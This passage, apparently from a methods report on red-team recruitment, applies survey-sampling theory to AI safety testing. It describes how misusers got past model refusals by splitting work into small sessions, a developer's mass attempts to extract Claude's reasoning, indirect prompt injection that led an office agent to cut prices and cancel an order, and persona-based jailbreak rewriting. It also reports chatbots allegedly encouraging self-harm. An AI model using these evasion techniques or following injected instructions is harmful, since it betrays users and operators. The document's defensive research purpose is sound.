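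That suggests a company shouldn't recruit only skilled hackers. But the 832 accounts are ones that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify. If highly skilled attackers are good at avoiding detection, the set is missing some people who would have strengthened the correlation. If Anthropic notices skilled users only when they do something alarming, the true correlation is weaker than 0.28. Guru and colleagues also found that the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

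Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and that was copying by a rival AI developer. The report is therefore weak evidence of how much those models would help an attacker.

### Attackers with no counterpart among testers

Some of the five resemble people whom companies have recruited, though usually in only one respect:

| Attacker | Closest testers | Main difference |
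|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Cybersecurity experts in OpenAI's network | The spies work as a team for months |
| Ransomware seller | DEF CON participants | The seller had a financial motive and far more than 50 minutes |
| Dating-app studio | None | |
| Bangladeshi propagandist | Regional-language experts in Singapore's challenges | No Bengali speakers from Bangladesh took part, and the tasks were bias and data leaks |
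| Yemeni weapons group | Biologists and chemists on Anthropic's panels | The group's expertise was in rockets |

The dating-app studio shows a gap that recruiting more people wouldn't fill by itself. Red teams usually ask testers to get forbidden output, but the studio's conversations looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges. Individual requests looked just as ordinary from a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to buy restricted goods, and from North Koreans who took remote jobs at American companies. According to heise online's *Threat report*, the North Koreans often lacked the knowledge the jobs required and had the AI do the work. An attack success rate can't capture such cases, because no individual answer counts as a success. A suitable tester would have experience running a fraudulent business, and would be given a budget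 and several weeks to try to run another.

Red-team participants also lack the persistence of people caught misusing models. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian who was developing spying software, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the same person spread the work over many small sessions. A tester who has only an hour will mostly see the refusals.

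Testers on multilingual rosters speak the languages they test, but attackers can use a model to work in languages they don't know. Anthropic describes someone, probably a contractor for Chinese state security, who tried to recruit informants in Syria without speaking Arabic. Claude wrote the messages in the local dialect, translated the replies and checked whether the approach was convincing. To test for this, a company would need a tester who can't read the language and a native speaker to judge the result.

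Rival AI developers also have no counterpart among red-team participants. One developer wanted Claude's reasoning as training data and tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would make Claude reveal it. That is nearly a third as many attempts as Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers made in eight months.

Red teams can also miss people because of where they live. The six weapons cases in Anthropic's report came from China, Russia and Yemen, and the biology cases came from places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The biology cases involved working scientists whose research could have both medical and military uses, and Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them meant harm. A company can't easily hire testers in countries where it refuses to do business, so its sampling frame will tend to exclude people like these.

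### What past attackers had studied

The misuse reports contain no confirmed biological or chemical attack, so the only evidence about how successful attackers were trained comes from before chatbots. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, killed more than 20 people with the nerve agent sarin in 1994 and 1995. Its chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. Aum also tried for years to make biological weapons under Seiichi Endo, who had left a graduate programme in virology. The group had laboratories and plenty of money, but those attempts caused no known deaths.

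The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States and sickened 17 others. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist with a doctorate who had worked on anthrax vaccines for the US Army for about two decades. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker resembled the specialists on Anthropic's expert panels. Endo had too much laboratory experience for the Boston trial but no doctorate, so he would not have fit well in Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists either. Tsuchiya's field is the one where Anthropic has consulted only two or three experts at a time. Neither Endo nor Tsuchiya worked alone, and no published trial has tested a group with Aum's mix of chemists, doctors and engineers.

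Aum's failure in biology suggests that a model could matter most to people who have some training and ample resources but lack particular pieces of knowledge. This is relevant to whether to test experts or novices first, but a handful of attackers over several decades is too few to estimate what proportion of future attackers will be like Endo. The cases are more useful for checking that a red-team roster includes the kinds of people who have already attempted attacks.

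### Who is missing from the misuse reports

Misuse reports also have coverage error, because they include only people who used a company-hosted model, were detected, and were among those the company chose to write about.

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers are entirely outside the frame, and some other attackers are partly outside it. A Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's report used Claude alongside a model on an internal network, where Anthropic couldn't see the prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes underground services that secretly run on commercial models. The AI company sees the service's account but may learn little about the service's customers.

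Detection depends partly on attackers' mistakes. Google discovered one automated hacking system because its operator had left a server exposed. Anthropic observes that people who openly state a malicious aim are often not very sophisticated. Careful attackers are therefore the most likely to be absent from the group that gets caught, although they matter most to a company that wants to know what its safeguards miss.

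The companies then choose which of the people they catch to report on. Anthropic presents its cases as notable and novel, and says they "aren't typical misuse". Counting the cases therefore can't show, for example, that a third of attackers are propagandists. Many smaller developers publish nothing comparable.

Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with people. The Bangladeshi propagandist had 29 accounts, while one account in a biology case served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anyone using the 832 banned accounts to estimate what attackers are like should first find out how many people those accounts represent.

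Google's reports have a somewhat wider frame than the others. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for May 2026 draws on activity in Gemini, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins. Mandiant can find attackers who have never used a Google model, but only if their victims notice the break-in and call Mandiant in.

### Estimating how many attackers nobody has caught

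Ecologists can't count every fish in a lake, so they catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and see how many have marks. This method, capture-recapture, also works with lists of people. Suppose one company lists 50 malicious groups, another lists 40, and 10 groups are on both lists. The first company has found 10 of the second company's 40, or a quarter. If it has also found a quarter of all groups, there must be 200:

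total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 50 × 40 ÷ 10 = 200

The two lists together contain 80 different groups, so 120 would remain undetected. Because the lists overlap so little, the 95% interval for the total number of groups is roughly 110 to 270, counting only chance error.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a group neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This is rarely true of AI companies' lists. Anthropic, for instance, found a Kenyan influence campaign after a tip from OpenAI. Attackers who use several models are also more likely to appear on several lists. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian campaign that returned after an earlier ban and also used other companies' AI tools.

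The answer changes quickly when the overlap has another explanation:

| What produced the overlap | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent detection of all 10 | 50 × 40 ÷ 10 | 200 |
| Tips from the first company explain 5 of the 10 | 50 × 35 ÷ 5 | 350 |
| Tips from the first company explain 8 of the 10 | 50 × 32 ÷ 2 | 800 |
| The lists share 5 more groups, under different names | 50 × 40 ÷ 15 | 133 |

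The second company's list shrinks in the rows with tips because the company would not have found those groups alone. The last row shows a realistic problem because companies give the same attackers different code names.

More generally, let θ be the number of times likelier a group on the first list is to be on the second than the average group is. Then

true total = θ × 50 × 40 ÷ 10

If θ is 2, the total is 400. If θ is 0.5, perhaps because a company doesn't publish cases that a competitor has already described, the total is 100. Analysts can't estimate θ from only two lists. With a third, they could estimate some of the dependence, but they would still have to assume something about groups missing from all three.

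Companies could improve the estimate by recording the date each of them detected a group and whether a tip led them to it. They could still share tips, which is more important than improving the estimate.

Even perfect records would not fix undercoverage. If another 300 groups used only models on their own computers, neither company could have caught them, and both lists would be unchanged. The estimate of 200 would still apply only to groups that used hosted models. It also would not include names or skills, so a company could use it to judge how incomplete its list was but not to decide whom to recruit.

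### Recruiting through attackers' contacts

Researchers use respondent-driven sampling to try to reach members of a hidden group directly. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced the method in 1997, and health researchers have used it widely with people who inject drugs. Researchers start with a few members of the group and give each of them a few coupons, often three, to pass on to people they know. They pay each participant for taking part and again for each successful recruit. After several rounds, the sample should depend less on who was in it at the start.

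People with many contacts are more likely to receive a coupon, so researchers give each participant a weight of one divided by the number of group members he or she knows. The estimated share with some characteristic is

share = sum of weights for people with it ÷ sum of weights for everyone

Suppose researchers interview 100 online criminals. Sixty belong to gangs and know 20 other criminals each, while 40 work alone and know five each. The unweighted share in gangs is 60%. If the researchers weight each person by 1 divided by the number of criminals that person knows, the weights add up to 60 ÷ 20 = 3 for the gang members and 40 ÷ 5 = 8 for the others, so the weighted estimate is 3 ÷ 11, or about 27%.

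The method needs a connected group whose members recognise one another, trust the researchers enough to take part, and report their contacts honestly. Attackers on AI platforms mostly don't meet these conditions. An online criminal may know others only by alias and has good reason to suspect that a coupon comes from the police. Payments would attract impostors, who would be hard to tell from real attackers. Anthropic found no connection between the hacking operations in its report, so a chain of coupons that began with the Russian spies would probably never reach the French-speaking activist who worked alone to attack political parties. An attacker with no contacts can't receive a coupon at all, and their weight, which is one divided by their number of contacts, would be undefined.

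Some people involved in misusing models don't know that they are. In an influence campaign that OpenAI exposed in October 2026, Russian operators hired people in Latin America to do research for a fake institute. Antoniuk (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that these employees apparently acted in good faith (*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

Recruitment through contacts can work for some kinds of crime. In St Louis around 1990, the criminologists Richard Wright and Scott Decker reached 105 active burglars through a former offender and his acquaintances, using a simpler version of the method without the weights. But burglars in one city meet in person, and a trusted go-between could vouch for the researchers.

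The most promising group for this method may be people who have left scam compounds. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes an operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that combined romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that about 100,000 people in Cambodia were being forced to take part in online scams. Former workers know one another, and charities already help some of them. They could show how a scam operates in several languages, though their bosses may have made the important decisions. Asking trafficked people to repeat the work could also do them serious harm.

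### Substitutes for real attackers

Other former offenders are easier to approach than active ones, and they know which obstacles made them give up and which only slowed them down. But a company can usually identify them only because the police caught them, so a sample of them has the same main bias as the misuse reports. Someone convicted in 2019 also learned to commit crimes without AI. Former offenders seem most useful for fraud, where an understanding of victims goes out of date more slowly than technical knowledge.

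Investigators have seen far more cases than any one offender has. Anthropic's team finds cases through detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. This breadth of experience makes investigators good at writing realistic assignments. For example, they could give a tester the dating-app studio's aim, budget and timetable instead of a list of forbidden topics. They are less suited to playing the attacker, since they know how the safeguards work and have learned mainly from people who were caught.

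Specialists in defence against biological and chemical weapons are the closest lawful match to someone like Ivins, and companies already use them as testers. Unlike most other testers, they can tell whether a plan would work, but secrecy rules may prevent them from using their most relevant knowledge in a test. Recruiting people with Endo's or Tsuchiya's level of training would be cheaper and cover a type of attacker that the specialists don't represent.

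Paid contests motivate participants better. A prize for breaking a model's safeguards gives people a reason to persist for weeks, and entrants don't need to belong to a professional network. Contests may also attract real criminals. One extortionist in Anthropic's 2026 report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies they had also broken into. Allowing anonymous entries might attract people who would never answer a recruitment advertisement, but the organiser would not know who they were and could end up paying an active criminal.

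Contests also favour attacks with a clear target that can be scored, such as a hidden phrase or a banned answer. They work badly for a romance scam made up of thousands of individually harmless messages, and a prize would not tempt a state intelligence service to reveal a technique it could use for years. To represent attackers like these, companies have to combine several imperfect substitutes. They need investigators to set the task and a team of skilled professionals to attempt it, with enough time to fail and try again. Automated attackers might supply the persistence.

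## Simulated testers for people who cannot be recruited

Organisers deliberately keep some people out of red teams. The 2024 exercise with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology accepted only adults, and the youngest age group listed for STAR starts at 18. Such rules protect children, since nobody should ask a fourteen-year-old to get a chatbot to describe methods of self-harm. The same concern applies to people in a mental health crisis, and some of them couldn't give informed consent.

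Both groups still use chatbots. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 13 to 17 million American adults and 5.4 million youths use general-purpose language models for their mental health. The figure for youths includes some people over 18. If half of the youths are minors, an adult-only roster leaves out about 15% of the Americans who use chatbots this way.

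Minors can take part in some kinds of testing. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) describes young people who looked for problems in AI systems and wrote thoughtful reports on what they found. Adults can also supply some of the missing experience. A nineteen-year-old may remember what she typed at fifteen, and someone who has recovered from a psychotic episode may be willing to describe what a chatbot told them during it.

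### What the lawsuits allege

In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that ChatGPT coaches users, including teenagers, to harm themselves and others, reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (*OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, Scripps News, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards and parental controls.

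A similar suit in 2024 alleged that Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, had contributed to the suicide of a 14-year-old. The company expressed its condolences and announced new protections for minors, and a year later it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the allegation never went to trial.

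The failures alleged in these cases involve people who weren't trying to make a chatbot fail and who often talked to it for weeks. An adult tester with an hour to provoke a forbidden answer is unlikely to find such failures. But the cases don't show that a different roster of testers would have prevented any harm, because the states' allegations are unproven and a company can know about a failure and still release its product.

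### Clinicians and adults posing as teenagers

Companies can consult professionals who treat the people they can't recruit. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that clinicians were commenting on how it defined and tested for worrying conversations, such as those involving emotional dependence. It added that these conversations seemed to be rare, which made them hard to measure.

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), clinicians' advice improved the judging of replies but did not make the prompts more realistic. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for judging replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, and human raters who applied the criteria largely agreed with one another. The researchers left the use of expert raters and prompts from real people with psychosis to future work.

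Clinicians' knowledge also has a coverage problem, because it comes from people who sought treatment or whose families sought it for them. It can miss people who confide only in a chatbot, since they may never have met a psychiatrist.

Adults can also pose as teenagers. In 2025, the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative had adults talk to Character.AI's characters for 50 hours through accounts registered to children. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. Using a child's account tests the product's age restrictions as well as the underlying model. But the adults decided where to steer the conversations and what counted as harm, so the figure doesn't show how often real teenagers encounter it. The adults may also have written what they imagine a fourteen-year-old would write.

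### Simulated children

Researchers can use a language model to simulate child testers instead of recruiting children. Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, instructed a model to imitate children in four age groups, from 6–8 to 15–17. For the younger groups, they allowed shorter messages, limited the vocabulary and made the output more random. Each simulated child had five-turn conversations with four models, including GPT-5, and GPT-4o judged most of the replies.

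The average safety score was 0.715 with the youngest group and 0.797 with the 9–11 group, where 1 is best. The researchers call this a drop of 11.5%, but they divided by the lower score. The drop is 10.3% when measured from the higher score.

The scoring also changed with age. A reply containing "meet up" could score zero if the user was supposed to be seven, but the same words were acceptable for a sixteen-year-old. This is sensible, but part of the drop may come from stricter marking rather than from how the simulated seven-year-olds wrote.

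To check the simulation, Murali and colleagues compared its language with recordings of real children and found no significant differences in sentence length, vocabulary or grammar. Matching recorded speech is weak evidence about how children type to a chatbot. The researchers do not claim to have replicated real children, and they point out that checking this would require large collections of children's conversations with AI, which don't exist. They also connected to the models directly, so the results provide little information about products with parental controls, such as ChatGPT for Teens.

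### Simulated patients

Steenstra and colleagues built a more elaborate simulation of people with alcohol problems. They wrote 15 personas, combining five types of drinker with three degrees of readiness to change, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro play them. Before each reply, the program interpreted the therapist's message based on the persona's beliefs and updated ten ratings, such as hopelessness and craving. Between weekly sessions, it wrote a diary of the patient's week and decided whether anything had gone wrong.

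Each AI therapist gave 30 courses of treatment, of up to four sessions each. One comparison group of simulated patients read a US government booklet about drinking instead. The researchers also included a deliberately abusive therapist, and every patient assigned to it left after one session. Patients completed 369 of the 720 planned sessions. The rest did not take place because the patient had dropped out or died.

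| Condition | Adverse outcomes | Suicides | Severe psychological crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, minimal instructions | 217 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini, therapy instructions | 262 | 1 | 2 |
| Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 268 | 4 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, therapy instructions | 362 | 1 | 12 |
| Government booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

The simulation exposed a failure that single prompts would miss. In one case, a simulated patient compared himself to a broken tool, and Character.AI's therapist chatbot accepted the comparison and developed it over many turns until it agreed that he was worthless. A clinician could see the problem in the transcript without believing that the patient was real.

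The numbers are much less credible. Four suicides in 30 courses of treatment is 13% within a month, far above the rate in any real group of people with drinking problems. It is also hard to believe that a public health booklet does more harm than every chatbot except the abusive one. These figures reflect Gemini's predictions of how the story would plausibly continue.

Nine psychology professionals and students rated the realism of the simulated patients at 3.77 out of 5 on average. One thought a patient sounded "like a dramatic Disney movie". The raters did not read transcripts from real patients for comparison, and each simulated patient can seem believable even if the group as a whole is unlike real patients.

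Steenstra and colleagues argue that human testers can't reveal the worst outcomes, because someone who is only playing a patient isn't really affected by the conversation. But a program simulating a patient isn't affected either, and can only predict how the conversation would affect a real one.

### How simulated people differ from real ones

Unlike realism ratings, *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated patients with real people who had the same total scores on psychiatric questionnaires. Seventeen models filled in the questionnaires as patients, and these simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than the real people. On questionnaires for depression and anxiety, the models reported every symptom, not counting suicidal thoughts, in at least 99% of responses with fairly high totals. Only 47% to 62% of real people with the same totals did. Simulated patients tend to have every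 symptom to some degree, whereas a real patient may sleep badly but concentrate well.

People were better than models at pretending. The researchers used data from 39 uninjured students whom an earlier study had asked to fake an injury for a reduction in tuition fees. These students answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same totals, while the models did so at most 37% as often. This somewhat supports using adults to pose as teenagers, although the students were imitating people their own age.

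The paper also explains why running a simulation more often doesn't make it more varied. In simplified form,

variety of answers ≤ information taken from the description + randomness of individual answers

If a description gives only one of four levels of severity and the model's answers are completely predictable, 10,000 runs will produce at most four different patients. Random answers add variety, but they don't reproduce the way real symptoms occur together. Giving the model a real patient's symptoms to put into words worked better, restoring between half and two-thirds of the missing variation in interviews.

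Simulated people are also too helpful. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) notes that real patients often withhold their history or play down their symptoms, while most simulated patients disclose whatever the interviewer asks for. To correct for this, the study used 127 scenarios written or selected by experts, some with guarded patients. Outside medicine, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and concluded that simulated users were so cooperative and uniform that AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

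The mismatch is larger for some groups than for others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in four countries do online shopping tasks with an AI agent, then compared the agent's success rates with those it had achieved with simulated customers. This table shows the average gap for people aged 18 to 34:

| Real users | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
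| White Americans speaking Standard American English | 13.0 |
| Kenyans | 15.6 |
| Nigerians | 17.6 |
| Indians | 18.9 |
| Black Americans speaking African American Vernacular English | 18.9 |

Each group had about 40 people, who did four tasks each. With so few people, even a perfect simulator would show a gap of four or five points by chance, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. The two American groups differed more when the researchers included older people, at 11.7 against 20.3 points. The researchers had not told the simulator to imitate any group, so the table shows whom a default simulated user resembles. A simulator told to imitate Indians might do better or might produce a caricature.

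Real users also made more mistakes. In a sample of failed conversations, human users were solely responsible for 62% of the failures in their conversations, and simulated users for 40% of the failures in theirs. This is a serious defect in simulated users for a company worried about confused or distressed people, because those people's misunderstandings are part of what it needs to test.

### Programs that attack better than people

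Many red-teamers might answer that none of this matters, because programs can now attack models and don't need to resemble anyone. The best evidence for this view is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a model the company trained to attack other models. GPT-Red practised against defending models that were learning at the same time, so it had to keep finding new attacks. In a replica of an earlier public contest, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%.

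The contest covered indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent may then follow them instead of its user's. In a separate test, GPT-Red got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or the time each side had, so the gap may partly reflect effort, but it is too large to dismiss. For this kind of attack, it hardly matters who the attacker is. An agent that leaks a file has failed whether the hidden instruction came from a teenager or a spy, and a program can check whether the file was leaked. A company would therefore probably waste money if it spent its budget on a demographically balanced group of prompt injectors.

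The argument doesn't apply to a lonely fifteen-year-old who talks to a chatbot every night. She isn't attacking the chatbot, and whether a reply harms her depends on who she is and what she has already said. A program trained like GPT-Red needs a clear signal of success, so someone would have to define harmful replies before it could search for them. Defining them takes clinicians and people who know teenagers.

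OpenAI calls human red-teaming "a critical part of our safety work" and says it will continue this work alongside GPT-Red. In its September 2026 summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported new rounds of automated red-teaming and said the model applied age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18. The summary gives no figure for the improvement.

### Adding invented people to automated attacks

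PersonaTeaming tries to bring testers' identities into automated red-teaming. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaTeaming*, built it on RainbowPlus, an existing program that repeatedly rewrites harmful requests using different attack styles, such as misspelling. The version that generates its own personas works as follows:

1. The program takes a harmful request from a standard test set.
2. A language model invents a persona to suit it. This is either an expert, with a profession and habits of behaviour, or an ordinary user, with details such as age, religion and wealth.
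3. The model scores how well the new persona and the current one fit the request, and the program keeps the one with the higher score.
4. The model rewrites the request as that persona might put it, while also applying RainbowPlus's instructions.
5. The target model answers, and another model judges whether the answer is unsafe.

For example, one request asked for an argument that women are less intelligent than men. A "political strategist" turned it into a question about which studies a campaign could interpret selectively to promote that idea.

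The researchers report that personas raised the attack success rate by up to 144.1%. The baseline, RainbowPlus without personas, succeeded in about 11% of attempts against GPT-4o, and the best persona succeeded in 28%, a gain of about 17 percentage points. (These rounded rates would give an increase of 155%.)

That result came from a single persona that the researchers wrote by hand, a "historical revisionist" who moved requests into the past. RainbowPlus already had a historical attack style, so much of the gain may come from using a successful style more often. Expert personas that the program generated reached 23%. Personas of ordinary users, the group that matters most here, reached only 13% to 15%.

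The gains were smaller in a follow-up, also called *PersonaTeaming*, in which Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested six models. The historical revisionist persona raised the average success rate from 15.3% without a persona to 25.7%, a relative gain of 68%. The two hand-written personas of ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, lowered it to 14.3% and 13.3%. Generated personas of ordinary users succeeded 16.0% of the time but produced the most varied wording of any condition.

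Varied wording doesn't show that real people would write these prompts. The phrases most typical of the stay-at-home mother persona's successful attacks included "mom discreetly" and "prohibition era". Few mothers write like this, and both papers acknowledge that the personas can be stereotypical. The 2025 paper adds that the method isn't meant to imitate how real people with these backgrounds would behave.

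The follow-up also let 11 practitioners write their own personas. Ten wrote at least one about themselves, and all were surprised by some of the resulting prompts. Several held back when writing as "I" but went further with an invented character. Using an invented character could make red teaming less distressing for people who would otherwise have to write abuse in their own voice. But all 11 evaluated AI systems for a living, so the study doesn't show what a teenager or a psychiatric patient would contribute.

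### What simulation can repair

Simulation helps most when a failure is rare but the simulating model can produce the inputs that trigger it. Suppose a simulated teenager has a one in 10,000 chance per conversation of using a phrase that makes a chatbot give dangerous dieting advice. Running 50,000 independent conversations would give a 99% chance of triggering the failure at least once. A company could run that many simulated conversations, but it could not recruit that many teenagers.

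If the phrase came into use after the simulating model's training ended, or teenagers use it only in private messages, the chance that it appears in any one simulated conversation is close to zero, and more runs won't help. The missing people are then outside the frame again, because the model hasn't learned how they write. This is likely to happen with the people who are hardest to recruit, because young children publish little text and people in a crisis may write nothing publicly until it is over.

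Using the same model for several roles makes the problem worse. In the first PersonaTeaming experiment, GPT-4o wrote the attacks, answered them and judged the answers. If it didn't recognise a coded reference to self-harm, it would be unlikely to use one as the attacker, might answer one carelessly as the target, and could mark that answer as safe as the judge.

For estimating a failure rate, simulated people can even do harm. If a company uses them to stand in for the share U of users outside the frame, then

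estimate = (1 − U) × covered mean + U × simulated mean

Subtracting the true mean leaves

error = U × (simulated mean − uncovered mean)

Without the simulation, the error is U × (covered mean − uncovered mean). Simulated teenagers therefore improve the estimate only if their results are closer to those of real teenagers than adults' results are.

Suppose 15% of a chatbot's users are teenagers, and the chatbot fails 5% of adults and 20% of teenagers. Testing only adults underestimates the overall failure rate by 2.25 percentage points. If simulated teenagers stand in for real ones and the chatbot fails 12% of them, the underestimate shrinks to 1.2 points. If they are so cooperative that the chatbot fails only 2% of them, it grows to 2.7 points. The company can't tell whether the simulation improved its estimate without some results from real teenagers.

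Companies already have some of this evidence, because minors and people in crisis are among their users. OpenAI's GPT-5 tests included conversations representative of real use. Such conversations show what people write, including their slang and misunderstandings. But a recorded user can't react to a new model's reply, and the records omit anyone who uses a different product or has given up on chatbots. The conversations are also so private that outside researchers can rarely study them.

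A company could combine these methods by basing simulated users on real conversations, with permission and with identifying details removed. Teenagers could then read some of the milder simulated conversations and mark anything that nobody their age would write. They wouldn't have to provoke a chatbot into harming them, and their corrections could include words that the model hadn't produced and the company's adult testers didn't know.

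## A recruitment plan worked through with numbers

Suppose a company can pay 200 people to red-team a new chatbot. Sampling theory can help it decide whom to recruit, how many from each group, and when to stop. The company and its figures are invented.

Each tester works for eight hours. In the first hour she tries to reach one goal, which a program picks at random, and the company uses these results to estimate a success rate. She spends the other seven hours looking for any failure she can find.

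### What the company wants to know

The company first has to define the rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack success rate is an estimate of some underlying quantity, which researchers often leave undefined. Defining it means stating what counts as success, what goals the attackers have, and what conditions they work under. Otherwise, comparing two rates can be like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

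The number of attempts is one such condition. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The company decides to estimate the share of its adult users who could get one of 20 forbidden outputs within an hour, in the language they normally use with the chatbot. Speakers of each language help write the list of outputs and judge the results.

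This rate applies to beginners. Kim and colleagues found that their participants struggled at first but improved markedly after their first success, so the same testers might do much better in their eighth hour. The rate also doesn't cover determined criminals, whom the company will have to study separately.

### Finding testers through several lists

The company has an advantage over outside researchers because it has a list of its users. It can pick accounts at random and invite their owners. But no single list reaches everyone, so it uses three:

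| List | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | Adults who log in and allow the company to contact them | People who use the chatbot without an account or on a relative's phone |
| Community groups | Some of those people, in areas where the two smallest languages are common | People who belong to no group |
| Professional bodies | Clinicians and fraud investigators | Self-taught people and criminals |

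All three lists miss children, and probably most people who want to hide what they do with the chatbot.

Survey researchers call this a multiple-frame design. Lohr (2021), in *Multiple-frame surveys for a multiple-data-source world*, describes a 1997 survey of American families that used one. Telephone interviews were cheap, but about a fifth of families in poverty had no telephone. The researchers therefore also sent interviewers door to door, who gave the full interview only to households without a telephone. These households supplied only 1,488 of the 44,461 interviews, but including them raised the estimated share of children in low-income households by about 3.6 percentage points. Many other estimates hardly changed, but the researchers could not have known that without the extra interviews.

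A person on two lists has two chances of selection, so pooling the testers without adjustment gives such people too much weight. Suppose 10,000 users speak one of the smaller languages. Of these, 6,000 are only on the account list, 2,000 are only on the community groups' list, and 2,000 are on both. Those on both lists succeed 45% of the time, perhaps because they have more practice with chatbots, and everyone else succeeds 20% of the time. The true average success rate is 25%.

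If the company picks one person in 100 from each list, it gets 80 people from the accounts and 40 from the community groups. Of these 120, 40 appear on both lists. People on both lists make up a fifth of the users but a third of the testers. The pooled success rate is 28.3%.

The statistician H. O. Hartley published a correction in 1962:

total = first list only + second list only + θ × overlap in first sample + (1 − θ) × overlap in second sample

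Here each term is an estimated total for that part of the population, such as the number of people who would succeed, and θ is a number the researcher chooses. Setting θ to ½, which is good enough for a red team, gives half weight to each person who is on both lists. The 40 testers then count as 20, and the estimate returns to 25%. Hartley also worked out the θ that gives the most precise result, but it differs for each quantity measured and can produce negative weights.

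The correction works only if the company knows which lists each tester is on. It can ask, but some people will forget an old account. Lohr's other conditions include a random sample from every list and the same measurement across lists. Community groups will mostly supply volunteers, so their samples won't be random. The company can still keep the measurement the same by giving everyone the same instructions, pay and judges.

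The company instead chooses the simpler design used in the family survey, and recruits through community groups only people whom the account list can't reach. Nobody then has two chances of being selected, so no weights need to be halved. Lohr quotes the survey statistician Joseph Waksberg's advice against more complex schemes "unless there is a reasonably good pay-off", and with 200 testers the simpler design is less likely to go wrong.

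For the search, none of this matters. A failure is equally worth fixing if the person who found it was on two lists.

### Four language groups

The company then divides its users into strata by language. The expected success rates come from earlier tests and are partly guesses:

| Language | Share of users | Expected attack success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% |
| B | 30% | 10% |
| C | 15% | 25% |
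| D | 5% | 40% |

Weighting each rate by its share gives a true average of 11.25%. A roster limited to languages A and B would give an estimate of 6.9%, about 4.4 points too low. It would also leave out the speakers of C and D, who would account for 51% of successful attacks.

Without strata, even a perfectly random sample of 200 users could contain from about 4 to 16 speakers of D. Sampling each language separately lets the company fix the number in advance.

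The company could divide users by age, country or skill with AI as well as by language, but four languages, three age groups and two skill levels would make 24 cells with about eight testers each. It therefore stratifies by the characteristic it expects to change the results most, and checks the others afterwards.

### How many testers from each group

Proportional allocation gives each language its share of the 200 places: 100, 60, 30 and 10. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed how to get a more precise average by putting more people where results vary more:

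testers in a group ∝ share of users × standard deviation

The standard deviation of a success-or-failure result is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. It is 0.22 for language A and 0.49 for D. Neyman's rule gives 76, 62, 45 and 17 testers.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that both rules come from the same calculation. Suppose each group adds a ÷ n to the total error, where n is its number of testers and a is a constant for that group. The best split makes n proportional to √a, because moving a tester from one group to another then brings no gain. If a is the square of the group's share of users, the result is proportional allocation, which gives the best guarantee when nobody knows how much results vary. If that square is multiplied by the variance of the group's results, the result is Neyman's rule.

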